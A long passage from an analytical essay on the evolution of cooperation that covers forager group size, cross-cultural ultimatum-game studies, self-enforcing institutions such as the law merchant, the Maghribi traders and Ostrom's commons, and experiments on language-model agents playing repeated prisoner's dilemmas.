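The Turkana are herders, and even living foragers are an uncertain guide to the distant past. The Agta trade an estimated 28 per cent of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and people in some camps work mostly in farming. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, challenge the picture of early humans living in small, mobile and fairly equal bands. They review evidence from 34 regions that people without agriculture often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal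 groups. Farmers and states have since taken over much of the richest land, where such groups were most likely to live.

If Singh and Glowacki are right, Hill and colleagues' average of 28 adults may be too low for many early societies. Average relatedness tends to fall as groups grow, so kin selection would be a weaker explanation of cooperation across the whole group. Reciprocity between pairs would also be a weaker explanation, because it doesn't solve the problem of free riders in large groups.

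### Fifteen societies and strong reciprocity

Around 2000, Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists took laboratory games to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They relied most on the ultimatum game, in which the first player makes the second a take-it-or-leave-it offer of money. If both players care only about money, the second accepts any offer above zero, so the first offers as little as possible.

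None of the fifteen societies consistently played this way, but their behavior varied much more than that of students in rich countries. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. The Machiguenga of Peru, who do little work together outside the family, made some of the lowest offers and hardly ever refused one. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need a full crew to catch anything, made the highest. Offers were generally larger in societies where people cooperated more to make a living or traded more in markets.

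Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and others, several of whom worked on the study, see such behaviour as *strong reciprocity*, a readiness to reward kindness and punish unfairness even at a net loss. Someone who refuses a low offer from a stranger loses money and gets nothing back later. These researchers argue that if people have evolved a taste for this, competition between groups can probably explain it but repeated dealings between self-interested individuals can't.

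Binmore, in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, admires the fieldwork but thinks it supports the opposite side. He argues that people playing an unfamiliar game follow habits from daily life, where they deal with the same people again and again. The Orma of Kenya, for example, gave generously in a public goods game. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger reported that her assistants immediately called it the *harambee* game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers punish people who don't contribute to these collections. Nobody could punish free riders in Ensminger's game, but the players may have behaved as though someone could.

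On this view, the differences between the fifteen societies are what we would expect from the folk theorem. Each society has settled on one of many possible equilibria, and its members bring the resulting habits to the experiment.

Binmore also points out that when people play a public goods game repeatedly with new partners each time, about 90 per cent end up free riding. He found no sign that players in the fifteen societies ever had the chance to unlearn their habits by playing the same game twice.

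The decline with practice is weaker evidence than Binmore suggests, because conditional cooperators also give less and less once they have met a few free riders. They may be reacting to other people's selfishness without any change in their own motives. Binmore also accepts that experience doesn't seem to change how people play the ultimatum game, which provides much of the case for strong reciprocity.

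The argument about habit is stronger, because a single anonymous game can't show whether generous players have a taste for fairness or are following a rule that benefits them in ordinary life. We would learn more by watching a society whose way of life changes. The Ache of Paraguay used to live by hunting and sharing, but recently had to take up farming. Binmore predicts that free riders will undermine the old sharing rules and that the Ache will move towards private property, though he could not tell from the field reports how far this had gone. Cultural group selection also allows customs to change, so to distinguish the two explanations we would need to know whether the Ache changed because individuals stopped gaining from the old rules or because they copied more successful neighbours.

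### Repetition and group competition together

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Charles Efferson and three colleagues, including Fehr, report that reciprocity often failed to last in their simulations when groups did not compete. They explain that their players choose how much to give, while players in the standard prisoner's dilemma only cooperate or defect, and that this small change makes reciprocity much more fragile.

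Suppose Ann and Ben each receive 10 units every round, and anything one gives the other is doubled. If both always give everything, each ends the round with 20. Now suppose Ben is lenient and gives 6 after receiving nothing, rising steadily to 10 as Ann gives more. Ann is slightly stingy and gives 3 after receiving nothing, rising steadily to 8 after receiving 10. Eventually she gives 7.5 a round and he gives 9. He ends each round with 16 units and she ends with 20.5, slightly more than if both gave everything.

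Ann wouldn't gain from this if Ben gave only 4 after receiving nothing, because she would end up with about 19.4. The threshold in this game is 5. But while everybody gives everything, nobody finds out how much others would give after receiving nothing, so that amount can drift above 5 by chance. Players like Ann then spread, and still stingier players replace them. Efferson and colleagues call Ann's strategy *ambiguous reciprocity*, because it raises low levels of giving and lowers high ones.

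Competition between groups can stop this slide, because a group that starts giving less produces less and is more likely to lose. The groups don't have to be very different; in the simulations, differences between groups made up only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies. Without repeated interaction, competition worked only when few people migrated, the richer group nearly always won, and migrants didn't take their gains with them before the contest.

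When both forces were present, the players often evolved to open generously with members of their own group and return more than they received, but to open low and return less with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples who live about 30 kilometres apart in the highlands of Papua New Guinea and remember no hostilities with each other. About 140 people played a single anonymous round, knowing only which group their partner came from. Each had 5 kina, about half a good day's wage. First players gave much more to their own people than to the other group. Second players tended to return more than they had received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was an outsider.

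Of the explanations the team simulated, only repetition combined with group competition reliably produced this pattern. The habits Binmore describes could also produce it. People who have spent their lives dealing with their own group have learned that its members return generosity, and have had little chance to learn the same about a group 30 kilometres away. Efferson and colleagues would answer that such habits still need an explanation, and that repetition alone doesn't create them in their model.

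How good that answer is depends on the model. In Nowak's model, large populations cooperated nearly all the time without competition between groups, but players had only two choices. Real favours vary in size, so Efferson's model is more realistic in that respect. But its players can't gossip about a stingy partner or leave for a better one, while people in forager camps can do both.

The prediction that repetition alone should make cooperation common has mostly failed, both among animals and in these simulations. The narrower prediction, that people give more to partners who give more, has held up almost everywhere. Reciprocity can therefore stay in steps 2 and 3 as one cause of early cooperation, alongside kinship and mutual need. Step 4 requires additional causes, because the largest cases of cooperation without a state, such as the Turkana raids, depend on rules that a whole people shares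 and enforces.

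## Institutions as bargains that enforce themselves

The Turkana punish deserters without police or courts. Most people now live under states, which pay specialists to punish, and this works only if the specialists do their job. According to step 5 of the account, they do it for much the same reason that Ann and Ben cooperate, and any *institution* (a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a market or a state) holds together for the same reason.

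### Who makes the army obey

Hobbes thought that agreements need a power able to punish those who break them. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan*. The payoffs in the standard game support his view. If a sovereign fines every defector more than 2 points, Ann does better to cooperate whatever Ben does, even if they never meet again.

But a sovereign is one person and can't collect the fines alone. In Hobbes's *Behemoth*, a dialogue on the English Civil War, a speaker considers using an army to make people obey the law, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" Hume made the same point about despots, who may rule their subjects by force but have to persuade their guards to obey.

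Suppose a soldier loses 1 point by obeying an order to fire on a crowd, because he hates doing it. If he refuses, he loses 5 points if his comrades are willing to arrest him and nothing if they aren't. He obeys if he thinks the chance of arrest is above 1/5. So if every soldier expects the others to obey, they all do, and if every soldier expects a mutiny, there is one. In February 1917 soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on crowds in Petrograd, then mutinied the next morning. The garrison had the same men and rifles as the week before, but much of it had joined the mutiny by evening, and the tsar abdicated within days.

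The guards also need a reason to believe they will be paid. Once a ruler has won power, he may be tempted to break his promises to the people who helped him, and no court will make him keep them. One remedy is a council where his supporters can see how he treats each of them, so that if he cheats one, he risks losing the support of all. Hobbes is therefore right that punishment can change the game, but a ruler's power to punish depends on what the people who serve him expect of each other and of him.

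### Rules and equilibria

The economist Douglass North defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society. Wallis and North (2013) use a version in which institutions are the rules together with the means of enforcing them, and organisations are the teams that play. This definition works well for explaining how firms will behave under a given tax law, but less well for explaining why anybody pays the tax. As Shepsle (2016) points out in *The Rules of the Game*, North takes the rules as given and asks how people will act under them.

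The rival view treats the rules as part of an equilibrium. A referee's whistle stops a football match because each player expects the others to stop and expects trouble if he plays on. Wallis (2019) explains that on this view enforcement comes from people's expectations about each other's behaviour, so nobody has to enforce the rules from outside.

Levinson (2011) shows why the second view matters for law. A majority strong enough to break a political promise may also be strong enough to ignore the court or constitution that protects it. Lawyers often explain why such a promise holds by pointing to these protections, but they then need to explain why the majority respects them.

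Written rules still matter on this view, because people learn from them which of many possible equilibria they are in. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe law without a central enforcer. Ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to deal with them, and they need a shared standard of wrongdoing so that they all refuse the same people. The two stones on a pile of driftwood gave the Yorkshire villagers such a standard. A written rule that nobody expects anyone to follow, like a speed limit on an empty road, is not really an institution.

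### The law merchant

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) is the best-known attempt to work out such an equilibrium in full. It is meant to explain how medieval merchants could trust strangers from distant towns when no state could seize a cheat's goods once he had gone home. In the model, no two traders meet twice and no trader knows a partner's past, so everybody cheats, however long they expect to stay in business.

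The model then adds a judge, who keeps records but has no police. Each deal now goes through these stages.

1. Each trader can pay the judge for a query, which reveals whether the partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who has been cheated can complain to the judge, but only after making a query at the start.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay compensation, though nobody can force the payment.
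5. The judge records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders make their queries, and they deal honestly if both have queried and both have clean records. Otherwise they refuse to trade, which counts as mutual defection. Victims of cheating complain, and the cheats pay what they owe.

Milgrom and colleagues' first numerical example is the usual game on a different scale. In the standard points, a trader loses 1 for making a query and 1 for making a complaint, and half of any compensation is lost before it reaches the victim. Ann gets 3 points from an honest deal, or 2 after the query, and 1 if there is no deal. The chance that she makes another deal with anybody is w.

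Suppose Ann has cheated and the judge orders her to pay 2 points. If she refuses, nobody will trade with her again, and she loses 1 point on every later deal, or w/(1 − w) in total. She pays if that total is at least 2, so w must be at least 2/3. Her victim gets 1 point of the 2, just enough to cover the complaint. Ann has to pay out the 2 points she gained by cheating, so she ends up no better off than if she had been honest. A higher fine would give both of them a stronger reason to behave, but Ann would refuse to pay a fine above w/(1 − w), and victims would then stop complaining.

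When the system is working, every record is clean, so Ann learns nothing from her query. She pays for it anyway, because without it she couldn't complain, and her partner would have no reason to be honest. By protecting herself, she also helps to keep known cheats out of the market. The higher the price of a query, the less a trader has to lose by being shut out.

| Price of a query | What an honest deal adds to having no deal | Lowest w that keeps traders honest |
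|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

When queries are free, the threshold is the same as for two people who meet repeatedly and play grim trigger, so a good enough record-keeper can make strangers in a market as trustworthy as long-term partners.

The judge could be corrupt, though. Suppose he threatens to report falsely that Ann has an unpaid judgment against her unless she pays him a bribe. In the equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues describe, anyone who pays once can expect him to take all their profits from then on. If Ann refuses, she misses a deal and the judge loses her fee. Paying would make sense only if she planned to cheat in this deal and then give up honest trade. That could earn her up to 3 points more today than refusing, but she would lose 1 point on each later deal. She therefore refuses if w is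 at least 3/4, and the judge gains nothing by demanding the bribe.

This covers only one kind of corruption. A trader with an unpaid judgment could gain up to 3 points by hiding it and cheating again, and could share the gain with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues call this the hardest problem and leave it unsolved.

They had in mind the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Their account of the fairs has not held up well. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public institutions enforced contracts there. In *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, a 2015 column on Naked Capitalism, Ogilvie denies that the fairs had private judges and describes a public court that operated throughout each one. Other scholars doubt that the law merchant existed as a legal code, as Truth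 on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* notes.

This damages the claim that merchants managed without a state, but step 5 doesn't depend on that claim. A public court also needs a reason to be honest. The rulers of Champagne could tax the fairs, so, much like the judge who depends on fees, they would lose income if merchants stopped coming. According to Ogilvie, the fairs flourished while the authorities offered their services to everyone, and business went elsewhere once those services were reserved for privileged groups.

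### The Maghribi traders

Scholars have argued for longer over a second medieval example, the Maghribi traders. These were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, whose letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily steal them or lie about the price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that a "coalition" kept the agents honest, because an agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose the business of the others.

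Merchants shun a known cheat, even if he is capable and never cheated them, because he costs more to keep honest. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 100 dinars and has a 90 per cent chance of still being in trade each following year. If other merchants will always hire him as long as he is honest, he can expect nine more years of commissions on average, so about 11 dinars a year is enough to keep him honest. Now suppose he is a known cheat whom only one merchant will employ, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the two have to part for some outside reason. He can then expect only about 2.6 more years of commissions, so his employer has to pay him about 39 dinars a year.

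Merchants save money by shunning a cheat only because they expect each other to shun him. If they expected each other to go on hiring cheats, a cheat would have as much to lose by being fired as anyone else, and a merchant could keep him honest for the same wage. Greif thinks the merchants of Genoa held something like this second expectation and therefore relied more on courts.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates, but say that the Maghribis also used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents.

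One disputed case concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Edwards and Ogilvie say the accusation was made in a court. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that the letter uses the word *majlis*, which could mean any gathering hall. Abūn complained that associates were ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into partnership with him. In another case, a merchant appealed to a court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what his agent had done. People who owed the agent money had begun to withhold it.

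Greif also counts lawsuits, and finds only four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. A low count proves little by itself, as Greif admits, because a court that everyone feared would hear few cases. Edwards and Ogilvie add that many legal records may not have survived. But the documents contain 13 cases in which a court settled the estate of an agent who died abroad, as the law required, and only six disputes over agents' conduct. Each agent left only one estate but worked for many merchants, so if merchants had routinely sued their agents, we would expect far more of these disputes.

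Greif has the stronger argument about whether reputation mattered. Edwards and Ogilvie are right that it worked alongside courts, but Greif says he never denied this. In his view, the courts, among other things, made cheating public, which is most of what the judge does in the law merchant model.

### Governing a commons

Merchants can exclude a cheat from future deals, but villagers who share a pasture or a fishing ground may find it hard to exclude a neighbour who harms everyone by taking too much. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users had often managed such resources for centuries under their own rules, although many economists had thought that the resources needed either private owners or government control.

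In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Paying an enforcer this way gives him a reason to fine innocent people, as the experiments on profitable punishment found, but in Törbel the neighbours could count the cows themselves and check whether a fine was deserved.

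At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers draw lots each September for named fishing spots. Each boat moves one spot along every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. Anyone who takes a spot out of turn meets the fisher whose turn it is, who has a strong reason to object, so nobody has to be paid or to volunteer to monitor the spots.

Ostrom compared cases that had lasted with cases that had failed and identified eight design principles. Most of these principles address problems that also arise in the models.

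| Design principle | What it does to people's incentives |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Outsiders can't take what members save |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with duties in proportion to benefits | Members gain by keeping the rules |
| A say for most users in changing the rules | The rules can change when conditions do |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Somebody notices cheating |
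| Penalties that start small and rise | One mistake doesn't end cooperation |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | People agree on who was at fault |
| Outside authorities who accept the users' right to organise | Offenders can't get officials to overrule the group |
| Small groups nested within larger ones, for big systems | Members can still watch each other |

The fishery at Bodrum, also in Turkey, was one of the failures. Newcomers arrived with bigger boats, and others began fishing for the tourist trade. The fishers split into several groups with different equipment and interests. They had no clear limit on who could fish and no place to bargain, and the local cooperative couldn't get them to agree.

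In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence largely supported Ostrom's principles. This eases the concern that, because she drew them from communities that survived, they might only describe what those communities had in common. The seventh principle limits what her cases can prove about step 5, since many of these communities depended on a state that left them alone and kept other people off their land. That still leaves unexplained what makes the state follow its own rules.

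### Limits on a ruler

*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* explains that no third party can enforce a ruler's promise to citizens, because the ruler controls the usual enforcers. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the citizens as the enforcers, who have to solve a coordination problem among themselves.

A simple version has one ruler and two citizens, who each have 8 points if the ruler respects their property. The ruler can take 3 points from either citizen. Resisting costs a citizen 1 point. If both resist, the theft fails and the ruler loses power, but if only one resists, the theft succeeds. The table gives the citizens' payoffs when the ruler tries to rob them both.

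| | Ben resists | Ben submits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| Ann submits | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Ann resists if she thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that Ben will. A ruler who expects them to resist together leaves them alone, and one who expects them to submit robs them both.

A cleverer ruler robs only Ann. Ben then has 8 points if he does nothing and 7 if he helps her, so in a single round he doesn't help. He may help if they face the same ruler repeatedly. Suppose that if he doesn't help her now, they will stop trusting each other and the ruler will rob them both from then on. Ben then saves 1 point today but loses 3 in every later round, so he should help whenever w is at least 1/4. But if the ruler reliably gives Ben a share of what he takes from Ann, Ben gains in every round by staying loyal to the ruler, and the arrangement can last as long as the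 ruler stays in power.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the crown attacked its Whig opponents while the Tories stood by. James II then turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 the two parties joined to drive him out. The 1689 Declaration of Rights listed what a king could not do. Weingast (2005) notes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises like this one.

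Such a list matters because citizens can't resist together unless they agree on what to resist. If Ann will rebel at a tax of 10 per cent and Ben at 15 per cent, the ruler can safely take 14. If both know to rebel at any tax imposed without parliament's consent, he can't safely impose even 1 per cent without it. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, studies citizens who judge a government by their own welfare, which is a private and unreliable guide. A farmer who has had a bad year can't tell whether the ruler stole or the rain failed, or what the neighbours think. A cancelled election is a much clearer signal, because everyone sees it at the same time.

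An agreement is easier to keep when the parties have less to lose. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics as well as mark the limits on government. A party that fears ruin if it loses an election may prefer to fight. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years.

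For decades the United States limited its political stakes by keeping a balance between slave and free states, which gave the South a veto over any attack on slavery. Weingast, in *American Civil War Project*, credits this rule with the country's stability and describes how compromises in 1820 and 1850 extended it to new territory. A third attempt at compromise failed in 1861, and war followed. The bargain was self-enforcing among those with the power to break it, but enslaved people, who suffered under it, had no part in making it.

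### When the bargain fails

The same comparison recurs in all these cases. Let g be what a person gains by breaking a rule once, and L what that person loses in each later round if the others respond. Let d be the chance that the others notice and r the chance that they then respond. Keeping the rule pays if

g ≤ d × r × L × w/(1 − w).

For the trader in the law merchant model, g is 2 and L is 1, and the judge makes d and r equal to 1. The table starts from these values, with w at 0.9.

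| What changes | Expected loss from cheating, for a gain of 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 |
| w falls to 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Others notice only 80% of the time | 7.2 |
| Others respond only 80% of the time | 7.2 |
| Being shut out costs 0.7 a round | 6.3 |
| All four at once | 1.8 |

None of the four changes would matter much by itself, but together they make cheating worthwhile. An institution can therefore weaken for years without visible trouble and then fail after one more small change.

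Shorter horizons lower w. A ruler who expects to be overthrown next year has little reason to protect next year's tax revenue. Poorer information lowers d, as when a judge's records burn or a market grows too large for gossip to reach everyone in it.

L falls when a party no longer needs the others. A king who can pay his soldiers from a silver mine loses little if taxpayers resist. Inequality can do similar harm between traders. In the model in *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, a cheat's gain grows with the size of the victim, so a small trader who deals with a large one is strongly tempted to cheat. If the two are unequal enough, repeated dealing can't keep them honest, and cooperation requires a formal institution with the power to punish.

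The last quantity, r, depends on belief, so it can collapse within a day even if nothing else changes, as it did among the soldiers in Petrograd. If Ann thinks that others will stop shunning cheats, she has less reason to be honest and less reason to shun cheats herself. Anyone who shares her suspicion acts the same way, which helps confirm it.

This inequality is easy to misuse, because it fits any outcome if we use an institution's survival or collapse to infer whether the parties still gained by it. To test it, a historian would have to measure one of the quantities before the outcome was known, for example by showing that a court's records had become unreliable while merchants still trusted it.

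### What the repeated dilemma leaves out

In the repeated dilemma nobody can hold Ann below 1 point a round, but a conqueror can do worse to her by burning her crops. If he can hold her to −10, she does best to obey any demand that leaves her with more than that. Step 5 is still technically true, because she gains by keeping to the rules, but only because he would punish her so severely for breaking them. The real bargain is among the conquerors, who have to stick together. After 1066 a few thousand Normans took over the land of a country with well over a million people, and put down each rising separately.

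People also obey rules because they think them right. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering. Those who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. The study relied on people's own reports of minor offences. A theorist can add a sense of duty to the payoffs, like Ann's remorse for cheating Ben, but the game then doesn't explain where that sense comes from. A belief in the law's legitimacy may depend on seeing other people obey.

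People build new institutions on existing ones. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) rejects Hobbes's starting point, in which each individual stands alone against all others, because humans everywhere live within some social structure. Greif and Laitin (2004) argue that game theory has to treat institutions as products of history that change from within. When conditions change, people look first to the rules they already know, because they expect others to follow them. The Normans replaced most of England's great landowners within twenty years but kept the English shires, shire courts and land tax.

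## How AI agents behave in these games

Most of the AI agents that researchers have tested in the prisoner's dilemma are *language models*, programs trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes decades of books and papers on tit for tat, so the agents start with a good deal of information about the game. Step 6 of the account holds that the incentives behind human institutions would keep working with advanced AI. The models in these experiments are weaker than the AI in that step, and weaker than the best models in use by late 2026, but they give some idea of what changes when the players aren't human.

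### Matches against the classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments that resembled Axelrod's simulated population. Six of them began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Strategies that scored above average became more common over five phases. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short explanation and chose whether to cooperate or defect. The models made almost 32,000 decisions this way. The table shows how often the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

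| Chance that a round is the last | w | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With the standard payoffs used here, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium only if w, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. Gemini's switch to defection at w = 0.25 fits this result. GPT-4o mini cooperated most at 0.25, where it had the least reason to. It once explained that cooperating could build trust if the match continued, although the chance of that was only one in four. GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

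The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. After cooperating with an opponent that defected, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such differences strategic "fingerprints". But they ran each of the main tournaments only once, and because of rounding, a strategy with two members had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third. This may be why one tournament at w = 0.75 ended with exactly the population it started with, which they take as a sign of an unusually stable balance.

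In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, most of them newer, in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told every model to maximise its own points. In single rounds, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then tried several remedies, including repetition and reputation. They also let players hand their choice to a mediator that follows a rule everyone knows in advance, or agree on a contract to pay one another depending on what each does. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, first with all six equally common and then after the more successful models had spread.

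| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner, w = 0.8 | 59% | 99% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent record | 32% | not measured |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection made cooperation rarer in single rounds and almost universal in repeated ones, as steps 1 and 2 would predict. Reputation was much less effective at sustaining cooperation. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. The extra information that players need to judge standing seems to have hurt cooperation, and Milinski's students made little use of it either. Oddly, raising w from 0.7 to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed cooperation between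 fixed partners and reduced cooperation based on reputation. A market in which AI agents seldom meet the same partner twice would therefore need more than published records to keep them cooperating.

### Strategies written in advance

In a May study, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write complete strategies instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer programs. These programs competed in a population of twelve, where successful players multiplied until one attitude took over. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each condition and used three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, another disguised it as something like a trade negotiation, and a third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took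 over, as a range across the three prompts.

| Model | Equal start | Two-thirds aggressive at the start | The same, with 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if success made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2–23% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2–24% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14–27% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 2–12% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

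Without errors, aggression always did worse than chance. From an equal start, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This isn't very surprising in matches of 1,000 rounds, since exploiters also ran out of victims in Axelrod's tournaments. Errors removed most of cooperation's advantage, as they do for tit for tat.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider best predicts how a population will turn out, but the table only weakly supports this. With an aggressive majority and no errors, changing the prompt moved Claude's figure from 12 to 59 per cent, while the four models' figures ranged only from 12 to 36 per cent when the prompt described the game directly.

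The prompts also told the models which attitude to adopt, so the results show how well each model can write an aggressive strategy, not how inclined it is to be aggressive. The neutral strategies are better evidence of a model's default behaviour. Under the direct prompt, these strategies cooperated with each other in 88 to 100 per cent of moves.

Each model had translated its own strategies into code, so poor programming could make a model seem less aggressive than it was. In August a follow-up, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026), used a single model to translate the strategies of four Chinese models. With equal starting shares and the direct prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 5 per cent of runs on average, the same as for the four Western models. The rates ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperation was the most frequent winner in only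 six of twelve combinations, but in nine when a different model translated a tenth of the strategies. Many of these contests were near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies that behave almost identically.

### What the models had read and been told

Small changes in an experiment can greatly affect how often language models cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small models whose weights anyone can download. When partners changed between rounds, several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people. The models Tewolde tested almost always defected in single rounds. Those models were mostly newer and were told to maximise their own points, and either difference could explain the gap.

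Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models were reasoning rather than reciting, because they could not have memorised the right reply to an unfamiliar opponent in a match of uncertain length. This is a fair point about particular moves, but the models could have learned from any textbook on the subject that cooperation is worthwhile when the game is likely to continue, and the prompts gave them the textbook payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is partly because the game is so common in training text. We can therefore infer little from these experiments about whether a model would recognise the same incentives in a dispute over a late delivery.

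Kasberger and colleagues also ran simple programs that learn by trial and error, without any human text. These tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperating was risky. Some of the language models' tendency to cooperate may therefore come from human writing, though the two kinds of program differ in many other ways.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether repeated play and rivalry between teams together raise cooperation, as Efferson and colleagues propose for humans. They called the choices "action a" and "action b" instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The combination raised cooperation in two of three models. However, the instructions also differed between conditions. Under repetition alone, each model was told to get the highest personal score, which gives it a reason to gain at its partners' expense. In the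 combined condition, it was told to get the highest group and personal score, and this difference may be enough to explain the result.

### People against artificial partners

People seem more willing to cheat a machine than a person. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reports nine experiments in which people trusted AI partners but cooperated with them less than with humans. In the 2026 experiment *Exploiting the machine*, 346 students cooperated about 15 percentage points less with artificial partners in later repeated matches. A gap in later matches is more informative than one at the start, because people's first choices in these games poorly predict what they do once they have some experience.

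The payoffs may explain why. Remorse can lower Ann's temptation to cheat Ben, but if she feels none about cheating a program, her temptation payoff returns to 5. A 2025 study by Deroy and others fits this explanation. People in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but people in Japan treated the two alike and felt much the same about exploiting either, so the readiness to exploit machines is not a fixed human trait.

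Repetition can keep people honest even without remorse. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated games and exchange messages with GPT-5.2. Cooperation was high, and at first comparable to that between pairs of humans in an earlier experiment. The conversations contained more explicit commitments to a strategy and fewer emotional or social messages than conversations between humans. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that conditional rules sustained the cooperation without the trust that develops between people. Step 1 never required that trust, but two people who like each other may forgive a mistake that would end a purely conditional arrangement.

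### Letting an agent pay for your cooperation

Many AI agents will act on people's behalf. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that AI was making the other person's decisions. When they weren't sure, they behaved normally and often secretly relied on AI themselves. This gives people who use an agent a reason to hide it.

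Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, modelled whether agents could make their human neighbours more generous. In the version where the agents always contributed to the common pot, the simulated people kept free riding, because a free rider's advantage doesn't depend on how many others contribute.

In another version, each player controlled the agents nearby, and the agents paid for their own contributions. Players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver on a slip road who can program other cars to give way and loses nothing when they wait.

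Only agents that copied the player's own choice changed the player's behaviour. Let k be the number of other players in the group, r the multiplier and ρ the share of the others who copy. Contributing pays if

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, this means that at least half of the others must copy Ann for her to break even. If half do, her 20 units bring in 30 more on average, and her share of the extra 50 units, after multiplication, is 20. Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a notice from Michigan State University, presents the study as showing that AI agents override human greed, but they did so only in this version. Somebody also has to pay for the copiers' contributions. An owner who had to pay would prefer an agent that free rides, so the policy would need enforcing like any other.

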